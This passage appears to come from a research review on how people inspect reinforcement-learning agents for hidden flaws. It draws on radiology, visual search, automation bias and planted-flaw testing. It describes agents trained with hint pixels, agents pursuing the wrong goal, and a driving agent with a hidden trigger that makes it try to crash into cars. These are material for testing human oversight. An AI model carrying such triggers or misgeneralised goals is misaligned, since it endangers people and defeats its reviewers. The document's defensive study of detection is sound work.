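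Real inspectors probably wouldn't miss as many flawed agents as the formula predicts. With a d′ of 1.79 and a prevalence of 1%, it gives a miss rate of 95%, but the radiologists in the clinic missed only 30%, presumably because they consider a missed cancer much worse than an unnecessary recall. How many flawed agents an inspector misses will also depend on how bad the inspector thinks a miss would be, which none of the experiments with pairs measured.

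Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how common flawed agents are in practice. Some flaws may be very common, given how many Atari agents failed when Blüml and colleagues made their games easier. An inspector who expects most agents to be flawed would make the opposite mistake, flagging sound agents as flawed. When students in one experiment knew that 90% of the cells in a set of images were cancerous, they reported more than half of the healthy cells as cancerous.

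### When people report too many rare cases

The prevalence effect can also disappear or reverse, and whether people get feedback seems to be an important reason. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in threshold was 0.97 standard deviations larger when people learned after every answer whether they were right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there, which teaches people to expect nothing. They also describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items one at a time without feedback and included more borderline items in a category as it became rarer.

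In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found something similar with images of galaxies. They asked 226 people to each classify 150 images as "smooth" or "non-smooth", without feedback. When 90% of the galaxies were smooth, people classified only 62% of the smooth ones correctly, compared with 72% when the two kinds were equally common. People classified 86% of the rare non-smooth galaxies correctly. The researchers suspect that people expected a more even mix and became uneasy after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the groups shown an uneven mix, people who switched answers after a long run of identical ones were more likely to be wrong.

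The prevalence effect might be weaker for agent inspectors than in laboratory searches with constant feedback, because inspectors rarely find out whether a verdict was right. But the radiologists in the clinic didn't get feedback after every mammogram either, and they knew from experience that cancer is rare. An inspector who has heard that nearly all agents pass may behave like them, while a newcomer who expects a fair number of flaws may flag too many sound agents as flawed. Researchers could test this by showing two groups the same agents and giving each group a different estimate of how many are flawed.

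### An experiment on labelling rare cells

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied people who label images used to train AI models. The task was to spot blasts, which in these images were cancerous white blood cells. The researchers first reanalysed laboratory data from students who knew the share of blasts in each set of images. When blasts made up 10% of a set, individual students missed 51.1% of them on average. The miss rate rose when the researchers took the majority vote of seven students for each image.

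This happens because voting strengthens whichever answer is more common. If seven people each have an independent 30% chance of missing a target, the majority misses it about 13% of the time. If each has a 51.1% chance, the majority misses it about 52% of the time. For the same reason, voting also increased the students' false alarms at 90% prevalence. At 25%, 50% and 75% prevalence, voting reduced both kinds of error.

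The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Blasts always made up 20% of the images that needed labels. A third of the images people saw came from a separate set with known answers. People received feedback on these images, and their answers to them counted towards the prizes. The researchers varied whether blasts made up 20% or 50% of the feedback images, and whether people answered yes or no or gave a probability using a slider.

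When 20% of the feedback images showed blasts, individuals missed around 35–40% of the blasts in the unlabelled images and wrongly reported 10–15% of the other cells as blasts. When 50% did, they missed fewer blasts and wrongly reported more of the other cells, so the two error rates became much more similar, even though blasts were just as rare in the unlabelled images as before. People were apparently setting their threshold by the images on which they got feedback. This also made sense for winning prizes, since only those images counted.

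Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers made little difference to individual miss rates but helped when the researchers combined nine people's answers. When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, combined yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the blasts, while averaged probabilities missed far fewer. An average of probabilities can use the difference between "certainly not" and "probably not", which yes-or-no answers don't record.

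The largest improvement came from correcting the probabilities afterwards with this formula:

ln(corrected odds) = α × ln(original odds) + β

The researchers chose α and β so that the adjusted answers fit the images with known answers as closely as possible. Suppose the average answer for a group of images is 35%, but 75% of them show blasts. With α = 1 and β = 1.72, the formula multiplies the odds by about 5.6, which raises 35% to 75% and changes the answer from "no" to "yes".

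Correcting each person's answers separately raised the individual miss rate to 58%, probably for the same reason as in the worked example: when blasts are rare, an accurate probability for an unclear image is often below 50%. Averages of these corrected answers missed about 55%. But when the researchers corrected the averages as well, the miss rate fell to about 9%, with false alarms at only about 3%. The improvement came from information already in the combined answers, which the usual 50% cut-off had wasted, and not from people getting better at spotting blasts.

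A review team could ask several inspectors how likely each agent is to be flawed and correct the average in the same way, but it would need many agents with known flaws to set the correction. For comparison, Epping and colleagues had 232 different cell images with known answers, plus rotated copies. Cells are also much more alike than flaws are, so a correction based on agents that rely on hint pixels might not work for agents with the wrong goal.

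### Bursts of frequent targets

Changing what people see during the work can also reduce misses. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, including forced delays and searching in pairs. The only one that improved detection of rare targets was to interrupt long stretches without feedback with short bursts of images in which targets were common and people received feedback. False alarms also rose, as expected if the bursts lower people's threshold for reporting a target.

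*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that doesn't interrupt the work. Students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the 250 displays. The researchers added 50 more displays with feedback, either in a burst in the middle or scattered throughout. Both methods improved detection, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. But saliency maps are more ambiguous than letters, which are hard to confuse once you look at them, so the rise in false alarms in Wolfe's baggage task is probably the better guide. With 980 sound agents in every 1,000, each extra percentage point in the false alarm rate means about ten more sound agents to investigate.

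The benefit also depended on which targets people saw in the extra displays. In a second experiment, students searched for either a T or an O. When all the extra displays contained the same letter, the students found that letter more often but became no better at finding the other.

Eye tracking in a third experiment helped explain this. In that experiment, 80% of the extra displays showed one letter and 20% showed the other. Detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, mostly because students looked at more of the targets. How often they looked at a target and still missed it didn't change reliably. They also looked first at shapes resembling the letter that was more common in the extra displays.

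Adding agents with planted hint pixels to a review could therefore train inspectors to look for hint pixels without helping them catch other kinds of flaws. The team would need to plant varied flaws, with each kind appearing fairly often. Feedback might help a little with the less frequent kinds. In Becker and colleagues' fourth experiment, students got better at detecting the letter that appeared in 20% of the extra displays only when they received feedback.

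Another approach is to remove the option of answering "nothing here". In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, people had to pick the item most similar to the target in every display, whether or not a target was present. This greatly reduced the effect, but the method flags an item even when there is no target. When other researchers then asked people whether the item they had picked was a target, the effect came back.

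Agent review may be able to avoid that second judgement. Inspectors could choose the most suspicious clip from each batch of agents, and developers could test the suspicion by changing the game, as with the hidden opponent in Pong. The decision to report the agent would then depend on the test result, which wouldn't be affected by how rarely the inspector had seen a flaw. Nobody appears to have tried this, and it would work only if the inspector's choice pointed to something developers could test.

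## Who should inspect, and what experience adds

Choosing experienced inspectors may help a review team less than experience helps radiologists, who read chest films faster than medical students do and usually more accurately. Radiologists get much of their skill from seeing huge numbers of images of one kind and learning what normal ones look like, and few people who check AI agents have had that kind of practice.

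### What experts see at a glance

In 1975, Kundel and Nodine showed radiologists chest films for 200 milliseconds, too short a time for their eyes to move to a suspicious spot. The radiologists still detected 70% of the abnormalities, according to *The Holistic Processing Account of Visual Expertise in Medical Image Perception* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2017). In another experiment, experts detected some nodules 15 degrees from the point they were looking at, or about 16 centimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away.

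The usual explanation is that experts process the image holistically. They compare the whole picture with a stored sense of what normal anatomy looks like, and anything that doesn't fit draws their eyes. Researchers call this first impression "gist".

*Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* describes two accounts of what gist contains, which may both be right. Gist could come from a particular spot and guide the eyes there, or it could come from the texture of the whole image and carry no location. The second account would explain why radiologists do better than chance after half a second even when they see only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, tested 23 radiologists on earlier mammograms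 of women who later developed cancer, including some mammograms with no visible sign of it.

Gist, or an expert's first impression of an image, is too unreliable to serve as a verdict. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists saw each mammogram for half a second on two occasions. Only 13 matched their own earlier ratings closely enough to reach 0.6, the minimum standard for reliability on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement between radiologists was 0.31.

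An inspector who has seen hundreds of saliency maps might also sense that something is wrong before knowing what, which could be a good reason to examine the agent more closely. But this sense couldn't help with the corner-seeking mouse while the cheese is in the corner.

### How experts search

*Expertise Differences in the Comprehension of Visualizations* (Gegenfurtner, Lehtinen and Säljö, 2011) combined 296 results from eye-tracking research in medicine, sport, transport and other fields, covering 819 experts and 893 novices. Experts' fixations were shorter than novices', with more on relevant areas and fewer on irrelevant ones. Experts also made longer eye movements and reached relevant information sooner. The size of these differences depended on the kind of picture and the task.

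Individual studies in radiology are less consistent. *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* summarises a review of 22 studies. Ten linked expertise to shorter viewing times, and four linked it to fewer fixations. Two found that experts looked at more of the image, and two found that they looked at less of it.

Kok, Jarodzka and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic viewing in radiology*, found that experts looked at less. They divided chest films into 49 squares and counted how many each person fixated:

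| | Share of squares fixated | Viewing time per film | Normal films judged normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 students | 62.9% | 39.5 s | 74.6% |
| 10 trainee radiologists | 57.5% | 27.7 s | 85.5% |
| 9 radiologists | 49.6% | 18.4 s | 91.1% |

Students and radiologists differed significantly in coverage and time, but their difference in accuracy fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). All the films in this analysis were normal, so the last column shows how well people avoided false alarms, not how well they found disease.

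In chest CT, the pattern reverses. Van De Luecht and Reed (2021), in *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer*, report that experienced radiologists covered 17% more of the lung than inexperienced readers and made 12% more correct detections. This may be because a glance can take in much of a flat film but only one slice of a CT stack. Agent video also changes from frame to frame, so a short, selective search isn't necessarily a sign of a good inspector.

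Brunyé and colleagues describe a study in which inexperienced pathologists looked more at eye-catching but irrelevant parts of an image than experts did, and went back to them nearly three times as often. A saliency overlay makes some areas eye-catching on purpose, so new inspectors may be especially likely to keep returning to the bright patches and neglect the uncoloured pedestrian.

### Does the first glimpse guide the search?

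Sheridan and Reingold also discuss an experiment that contradicts a simple version of the holistic account. Experts and novices saw a medical image for 250 milliseconds, then searched it through a small window that moved with their eyes, with the rest of the image hidden. If the first glimpse shows experts where to look, the preview should have helped them. But it didn't make either group more accurate, and it sometimes made them worse.

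Sheridan and Reingold suggest that experts use their wide view throughout the search. The small window would have prevented this, for example by stopping people from comparing a suspicious spot with the tissue around it. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the account harder to disprove. The preview may also have drawn people towards harmless features that resembled disease.

Other evidence suggests that holistic processing helps only with some pictures. According to *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, it helped experienced radiologists with whole chest X-rays but played little part when they saw isolated nodules. The radiologists did worse when the images were upside down, even with extra time.

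If agent inspectors develop a similar skill, they will probably need to see the whole frame in its usual orientation and colours. Cropping the screen or changing the maps' colour scheme could prevent them from using some of what they have learned.

### Expertise is narrow

Expertise in radiology doesn't make people better at searching in general. Sheridan and Reingold cite experiments in which radiologists did no better than novices at finding Waldo, the character hidden in crowded picture-book scenes, or the word NINA hidden in drawings. Even within medicine, learning to read chest X-rays doesn't directly prepare someone to read mammograms.

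Someone who has inspected a thousand Breakout agents may have little advantage when inspecting driving agents. Experience with blur maps may also help little with attention maps of the same game, because what counts as normal depends on the method.

### Learning from examples with feedback

Trainee radiologists mostly learn by rules. *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs* notes that their teachers rarely group many examples of the same kind of X-ray or give immediate feedback on each one. Perceptual training does both, and it suits skills that are hard to put into words, such as telling a man's face from a woman's.

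DiGirolamo, DiDominica and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning*, trained 20 undergraduates to recognise normal skin tissue and four kinds of disease under the microscope:

1. The student saw an image and chose one of the five categories.
2. The program gave the correct answer and, if the tissue was diseased, highlighted the affected area.
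3. Categories that the student found difficult came up more often. A category was finished after three correct answers in a row, each within a time limit.

Training took 45 minutes on average and about 315 images, including repeats. The students then saw each image for half a second and judged whether it was normal. Their sensitivity (d′) was 1.06, which corresponds to about 70% correct when half the images are abnormal. They did almost as well on new images (1.03) as on familiar ones (1.10), so they hadn't just memorised the pictures.

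When students felt they knew the answer, those who had needed fewer images to learn the normal category also detected abnormalities better. The number of normal images they had needed explained 44% of the variation in detection between them, while the number of diseased images made no difference. If the quick learners had simply been better at the task, they should also have needed fewer diseased images. DiGirolamo and colleagues conclude that teaching people to recognise normal tissue may improve detection.

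These students were still far from expert. On new images with no time limit, they chose the right category 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

Perceptual training has produced stronger results on easier tasks. *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs* describes experiments by Chen and colleagues in which novices looked for fractures on pelvic X-rays. After several hundred examples, the best five novices reached about 90% accuracy, similar to qualified radiologists. Training with more images also made people better at judging new ones. But novices did better than chance even before training, so fractures may be unusually easy to see.

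In *Eye-Tracking as a Lens into Expertise Development in Visual Search*, Papesh, Hout and colleagues (2025) followed people as they learned to find subtle anomalies in a laboratory task. Everyone improved with experience, but those who received perceptual training improved faster. Experience helped people both to scan the images and to recognise what they found, so similar training could reduce two of the three kinds of miss.

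### Teaching a fixed viewing order

Many radiology textbooks instead teach students to look at the parts of an image in a fixed order so that they don't skip any. In a second experiment, Kok's team randomly assigned 75 medical students to one of three kinds of training. One group learned to check the windpipe first, then the other structures in a set sequence. Another divided the film into nine squares and inspected all of them, in any order. The third looked at whatever caught their attention.

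| Training | Share of squares fixated | Abnormalities found | Time before looking at an abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 64.6% | 45% | 12.0 s |
| Every square | 66.7% | 39% | 10.6 s |
| Whatever catches attention | 59.7% | 47% | 6.7 s |

The group that inspected every square of the film found significantly fewer abnormalities than the group that looked wherever their attention led, and the fixed order gave no advantage. Van De Luecht and Reed report another chest X-ray study in which systematic viewing did not improve detection.

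The students had only one training session, and some abandoned their method when they saw an obvious abnormality, so longer practice might have helped. But the result makes sense if most misses happen after people have looked, because a viewing order can't teach anyone to recognize the nodule it leads them to. Kok and colleagues cite research in which radiologists looked at abnormalities for up to five seconds without reporting them.

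A fixed routine can hinder people who already have their own way of searching. Kok's team describes earlier work in which a systematic checklist made radiologists perform worse, apparently by interrupting their habits.

The full checklist that reduced misses in the laboratory search named the targets, while viewing routines mostly list places to look, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Kok and colleagues recommend letting people search freely, then having them check their conclusions systematically. They cite research on heart recordings in which beginners did well when they trusted a feeling of familiarity but also went through a list of features before giving a diagnosis.

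Someone inspecting an agent could likewise watch the clip freely before going through a checklist of possible flaws. Dividing the game screen into squares and studying each one would probably waste time.

### Experienced readers also follow wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether experience protects people from a misleading tool. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. What appeared to be an AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

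| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than the less experienced ones, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. When the suggestions were right, the three groups' accuracy differed by less than three percentage points. A team that tested its inspectors only on cases where the tool worked would therefore see little benefit from experience.

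The figures probably exaggerate the problem in ordinary practice. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the AI was simulated, it was wrong far more often than real systems are, and no patient depended on the answers. The table also compares bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so part of each drop comes from losing a helpful hint.

A BI-RADS category suggests a verdict more directly than a saliency map does. In agent review, a closer equivalent would be a program that labels agents "sound" or "suspicious", or a developer's note that the agent has passed its tests. Inspectors should probably give their own answer before seeing the label or the note.

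Teaching people about AI may not be enough to protect them from its mistakes. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors from a language model reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the problem, but it didn't eliminate it. In another experiment, wrong advice did about as much harm when doctors thought it came from a human expert, so the problem isn't specific to machines.

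Experienced people might also lose some skill if they always have help. Sánchez reports on 19 experienced doctors in Poland who searched for adenomas, growths in the colon that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients during the three months before their clinics introduced an AI detector, and in 22.4% during the three months after. Patients may have differed between the two periods, so this is only early evidence that regular AI help weakens skill. Still, it's a reason for agent inspectors to keep judging some clips without the overlay.

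### Three kinds of knowledge

Someone inspecting an agent may know a lot about the task, the learning algorithm or the explanation method, and each kind of knowledge helps them catch different flaws.

Someone who knows the task can list what a competent player or driver would respond to. That knowledge also helps them judge whether an agent's odd habit matters, which people in the Pacman study with counterfactual images seemed to find difficult.

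Someone who knows how agents learn can guess which flaws training is likely to produce. For example, they would want to see cases with the cheese away from the corner. They might also work out why the strategy-game agent predicted penalties for harming its own side, since they would know that agents make random moves during training.

Inspectors who know the explanation method are less likely to misread its colours. For example, an inspector who knows that SARFA tends not to highlight the score display won't take a dark display as proof that the agent ignores the score.

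An experienced driver may understand driving but not machine learning, and the reverse may be true of a machine learning engineer. Engineers may also use an explanation method without understanding it. Atrey and colleagues surveyed specialists' claims about Atari saliency maps and found that the specialists had tested hardly any of those claims. This suggests that practitioners can trust such maps too much, though it doesn't show whether lay people would be more careful.

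Towers and colleagues tested whether prior knowledge of AI, prior knowledge of the game, age, gender or education predicted how accurately people identified the goals of Ms. Pacman agents. They concluded that none did.

The evidence for this is weak. The characteristics together explained 22.1% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.221). With 100 people, five unrelated variables would explain about 5% by chance, so 22.1% would be a sign that at least one of them mattered. But if the researchers split the answers into 15 variables, chance would explain about 15%, and the result would be unremarkable. We also can't tell from a combined figure whether AI knowledge in particular helped. Since the participants came from a general crowdsourcing site, the study probably included few people who build agents for a living.

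People who took longer over the whole set of questions tended to get more of them right, with a correlation of 0.325. Towers and colleagues call this correlation weak, but it would explain about 11% of the variation in accuracy, half as much as all the personal characteristics combined.

The dog-breed study included people with and without machine learning experience, but its median ratings combine the two groups, so we can't tell from them whether the practitioners were better at rejecting flawed classifiers. A fairer test would give engineers, experts in the task and lay people the same sound and flawed agents, and compare their miss rates and false alarm rates. Until a team has such results for its own inspectors, it would be safer to have people with different kinds of knowledge review each agent than to choose a single reviewer by job title.

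### A training set for agent inspectors

Radiologists get far more practice than any agent inspector. DiGirolamo and colleagues cite an estimate that a radiologist must interpret an image every three or four seconds throughout an eight-hour day, or 7,200 to 9,600 images. Some patients later have a biopsy or another scan, which can show whether the first reading was right.

Agent inspectors seldom get an answer like that. If they approve an agent that relies on the wrong cue, the mistake may go unnoticed unless the cue changes. If they report an agent, developers may retrain it without finding out what was wrong. Years of such work could make inspectors more confident without making them more accurate.

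Planted flaws could supply the missing answers. If trainees need about 315 examples, as the skin tissue experiment roughly suggests, and each agent provides eight clips, the team would need around 40 agents. Forty is probably too few, because clips of the same agent look alike and trainees might learn to recognise individual agents instead of flaws.

A large share of those agents should be sound. Developers could train the same kind of agent many times from different random starting points, so trainees can see how much normal maps vary. Someone who has seen only one sound agent can't tell whether a bright scoreboard is unusual.

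The team would also have to check every label by changing the game, because feedback based on wrong labels would teach inspectors to make mistakes. An agent trained with hint pixels may not have learned to use them, and a supposedly sound agent may have a flaw that nobody planted.

After each answer, the program should show where the sign of the flaw was, as it did with the diseased tissue. If the policy ignored a pedestrian, the program would have to outline the pedestrian, because the map has no colour there. If the policy learned the wrong goal, the program should show a second clip in which the intended and learned goals lead to different actions.

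Some training examples should show no sign of the flaw. The best answer to these would be to ask for another scene, so the program should offer that option alongside "sound" and "flawed". Otherwise, trainees would learn to read meaning into every map.

Finally, the team should test trainees on agents they haven't seen, including some with a kind of flaw that wasn't in the training. Trainees who catch only the familiar kinds have learned to recognise the planted flaws but not to find new kinds.

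## Running a review and measuring what it misses

Trained inspectors still need a set order of steps to follow. Research on agents, radiology and visual search supports parts of such a procedure, but nobody has tested a complete one. A team that adopts one should therefore measure how often flawed agents get past its inspectors, which it can do by adding agents with known flaws to the review without telling the inspectors.

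### An order of work

What inspectors see first can affect what they look for afterwards, so a sensible review leaves the maps until the third step and the verdict until the end:

1. List candidate flaws. Before seeing the agent, inspectors write down what a competent player or driver would respond to, which irrelevant cues the agent could have learned, and which other goals would have earned the same reward in training. This gives them something specific to recognise. The step is borrowed from laboratory search, where a full checklist reduced misses, and nobody has compared agent inspectors with and without a list.
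2. Watch the agent without maps. Some flaws are obvious in ordinary video, and an overlay could draw the eyes away from whatever the agent ignores. The reason for putting this before the maps comes from radiology. In the Breakout and Space Invaders experiments, everyone saw the plain video first, so we can't tell whether the order helped.
3. View the maps beside those of a sound agent, to see which highlights are normal. People had such a comparison in both experiments where they did fairly well at picking out a flawed agent, but no experiment has measured how much it helped.
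4. Record each suspicion. Inspectors note the frame, the object and what they think the agent has learned, before discussing it with anyone. This guards against forgetting and turns a vague impression into something the team can test. Researchers have tried a similar step on an agent, with good results.
5. Test each suspicion by changing the input, for example by hiding or moving the object. Researchers have done this with many agents and exposed flaws that the maps left ambiguous. Whether ordinary inspectors would choose good tests is unknown.
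6. Decide. If no test could separate the harmless explanation from the flaw, the verdict should be "unresolved" instead of a pass. Nobody has tested whether delaying the verdict reduces misses.

The best evidence for the fourth step comes from Khanna and colleagues, who adapted the after-action review, a debriefing method the US Army developed for training. Their 65 participants had played strategy games but never taken an AI course. They watched an agent play a game they knew it would lose. At two points, they predicted its next decision, watched what it did, and then marked problems in a diagram of the moves it had considered.

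About half of the participants also followed the review procedure. They had to say why they thought the agent had acted as it did and what they would change, and they answered similar questions about every problem they marked. They also had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another.

| | Problems reported per person | Share of the ten known bugs found | Share of reports that were known bugs |
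|---|---|---|---|
| Without the procedure | 6.3 | 8% | 12% |
| With the procedure | 13.2 | 23% | 18% |

People who followed the procedure reported about twice as many problems. If their reports had been no more accurate than the other group's, they would have found about 17% of the bugs. They found more than that, so the procedure seems to have made their reports more accurate as well as more numerous.

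The participants missed 77% of the bugs, even though they had spent at least half an hour in a tutorial and knew there were problems to find. The diagram also showed the agent's predictions about future moves, which a saliency map can't show. The result is a good reason to make inspectors explain each suspicion in writing, but it doesn't show how many flaws they would find with saliency maps.

An eye tracker could help with the notes. Wu and Wolfe describe work by Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski in which radiologists learned which spots they had looked at for a long time without marking. This feedback helped, unlike showing people everywhere they had looked. A review program could likewise display, "You spent four seconds on this billboard. Do you want to add it to your notes?"

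### Searching for clips instead of watching a fixed set

An inspector who suspects a flaw usually wants to see more examples. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) let people search for them. It is the study whose driving agents changed their behaviour when a hidden trigger appeared.

The user fills in drop-down menus to describe how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between. For example, one query is for clips in which the agent starts in lane 1 behind another car, is at some point no longer behind a car, and ends in lane 4. The program turns the query into a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events. It then builds a simple machine that reads the recorded driving step by step until it reaches the end of a matching clip, then reads backwards to find the beginning.

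People without training in logic could use the menus. In a test with 38 participants, about 90% gave the right answer on four of six questions that asked them to match queries with clips or descriptions. Most mistakes came from ignoring the condition on what happens in between, or from confusing "behind" with "in front of".

The second test was closer to inspection. Thirteen graduate students saw two videos of the agent that tried to crash into other cars. Its trigger was being in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, but the researchers told the students only about the crashes. The students guessed the trigger, then checked their guesses, eight by using queries and five by browsing 40 clips that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had chosen. An exact answer earned 3 points and a partly correct one earned 1. Before checking, a student who included the exact trigger among several guesses earned 2.

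| | Average score before checking | Average score after checking | Exact final answers | Clips watched while checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4 of 8 | 30 |
| Fixed clips | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 of 5 | 47 |

Three of the five students with fixed clips had guessed the exact trigger but gave it up for a vaguer answer. To confirm that both the lane and the other car matter, a person needs to see the agent in lane 2 without a car below it, and in another lane with a car below it. They can find these situations with a query. One student with the fixed clips complained that "watching the same behavior again and again would not help my confidence".

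The figures are weak evidence that queries are better. The students with fixed clips started a full point ahead, although both groups had based their first guesses on the same two videos. Some narrowing of that gap would be likely by chance, and so would a difference like four out of eight against one out of five. Queries can also only find behaviour that has been recorded, and users have to think of the right question. One student with queries became more confident in an answer that was only partly right.

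The two approaches probably suit different steps. Clips selected by a program can suggest flaws the inspector hadn't thought of, and the inspector can then use queries to find examples for checking them. If the recordings contain no suitable example, the team has to create one by changing the game.

### Measuring misses with planted flaws

A team can't learn its miss rate from ordinary reviews, because a flawed agent that passes review looks the same in the records as a sound one. Airports have the same problem with baggage screening, since real bombs are so rare that a screener could be bad at finding them for years without anyone noticing.

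Their solution is threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and gives the screener feedback. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that many airports also use the results to check their staff. Under EU rules, screeners who find too few of the added items must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Screeners typically find 80–90% of the items, and at the airport in this study they found 88%.

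An agent review team could do the same by adding agents with planted flaws to the normal queue. Inspectors would know that such agents exist but not which ones. Someone who doesn't inspect agents should plant the flaws. As with training examples, the team should check both the flawed and the sound agents by changing the game.

If inspectors miss 6 of 30 planted flaws, the measured miss rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 39%. The team can't tell whether its inspectors miss one flaw in twelve or more than one in three. If they missed 24 of 120 planted flaws, the rate would still be 20%, but the interval would narrow to 13–28%.

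Even inspectors who catch all 30 planted flaws could have a miss rate of nearly 10%. If their true miss rate were 9.5%, they would still have about a 5% chance (0.905³⁰) of catching all 30. The shortcut for random clips also applies here (3 ÷ 1% = 300), so inspectors would have to catch about 300 planted flaws without a miss to rule out a miss rate above 1%.

These calculations treat each planted flaw as a separate test. If five inspectors review the same six agents, the team has 30 verdicts but only six agents, and one difficult agent could account for five misses. An overall rate can also hide a high miss rate for one kind of flaw. If 15 of the 30 agents rely on hint pixels and the other 15 ignore pedestrians, all six misses might be in the second group. The miss rate for that kind of flaw would then be 40%, with an interval from 16% to 68%.

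### Why planted flaws may be easier to find

A high score on planted flaws is only reassuring if real flaws are about as hard to find. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate how realistic 600 of the airport images were, and the screeners judged 34% unrealistic. In some, the added item seemed to pass through another object or lay at an odd angle. In others, the image looked fine but showed an item where no terrorist would have put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

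The problem was much worse when the software added items to trays of loose belongings (65%) than to bags and suitcases (8%). Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overestimates how many real threats screeners would find. The hit rate is still useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on the added images also tend to do better on a certification test.

Planted flaws in agents could be too easy to catch for similar reasons. Hint pixels are in the same place in every frame, while a natural flaw might affect only a few decisions. Experimenters also tend to keep the agents that clearly learned the flaw. For example, a classifier that changed half of its answers when the cue was added would be a serious problem in practice, but Adebayo's team wouldn't have counted it as flawed, so nobody tested whether people could recognise one.

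Researchers can make even naturally occurring flaws easier to detect when they prepare them for an experiment. Khanna's team took its ten bugs from mistakes the agent had made, but exaggerated those whose effects were hard to notice. Olson's team, by contrast, rejected flaws that were obvious in ordinary video, so its blind agent may have been harder to detect than many natural failures.

A team can make its tests more realistic by using flaws found in practice. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (2024) describes a study in which 15 experts searched for five faults in an agent's training program. The researchers took the faults from problems that programmers had reported online, and marked their locations to save time. Marking the locations would defeat the purpose of testing an inspector.

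Developers could also train many agents in the normal way, test them in changed games, and keep the ones that fail as test cases. These flaws would be natural, but they would include only the kinds that the tests could detect. Before using any test case, someone should check that nothing else gives it away, such as a different video length or an unusually low score.

### Testing the explanations

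Planted flaws can also show which explanations are worth giving to inspectors. Researchers have proposed several other ways to compare explanations without relying on people's opinions of them. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* by Gyevnar and Towers recommends five measures for people who are checking an agent's behaviour. The examples come from a small game in which the agent is a soldier who protects farmers from skeletons:

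- Next action: can people predict whether the soldier will move north or attack? This is easy to score, but people might guess correctly without understanding the agent's plan.
- Overall goal: can people choose the soldier's goal from a list, such as protecting farmers or dying as soon as possible? Researchers have to train a separate agent for each goal.
- Sub-goal: can people tell that the soldier is heading for the nearest bridge? This suits long tasks, but there is no agreed definition of a sub-goal, so researchers may have to label them by hand.
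- Counterfactual policy: can people say what would have to change for the soldier to act differently, such as moving a farmer closer? Researchers can easily check whether a change works, but finding the smallest one takes a lot of computing.
- Time taken: how long do people need to answer? This is easy to record but varies a lot for unrelated reasons.

The counterfactual measure is probably the most useful for inspection. Someone who can predict that removing a billboard would stop a car from braking understands the flaw and knows how to test for it. But none of the five measures tests whether a person can tell if the agent is sound. A person could predict every move of the corner-seeking mouse and still think the corner was its intended goal.

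Explanations can also make these tests meaningless by containing the answer. If an explanation states the agent's next action or goal, people only have to read it to score perfectly.

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a more practical test called EvalXRL. They would give a broken agent and an explanation method to a coding agent, which is a language model that can read and run programs, and ask it to repair the broken agent. The result would be:

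repair score = (performance after repair − performance when broken) ÷ (performance without the fault − performance when broken)

If an agent scores 100 without the fault, 20 with it and 80 after the repair, the repair recovers 60 of the 80 lost points, for a repair score of 0.75. Repair scores below 0 count as 0, and those above 1 count as 1. The coding agent would also attempt the repair without an explanation. If that attempt raised performance only to 60, the repair score would be 0.5, and the explanation's contribution would be the difference, 0.25. In another comparison, the coding agent would receive a plain description of the fault, to show roughly how much a very good explanation could help.

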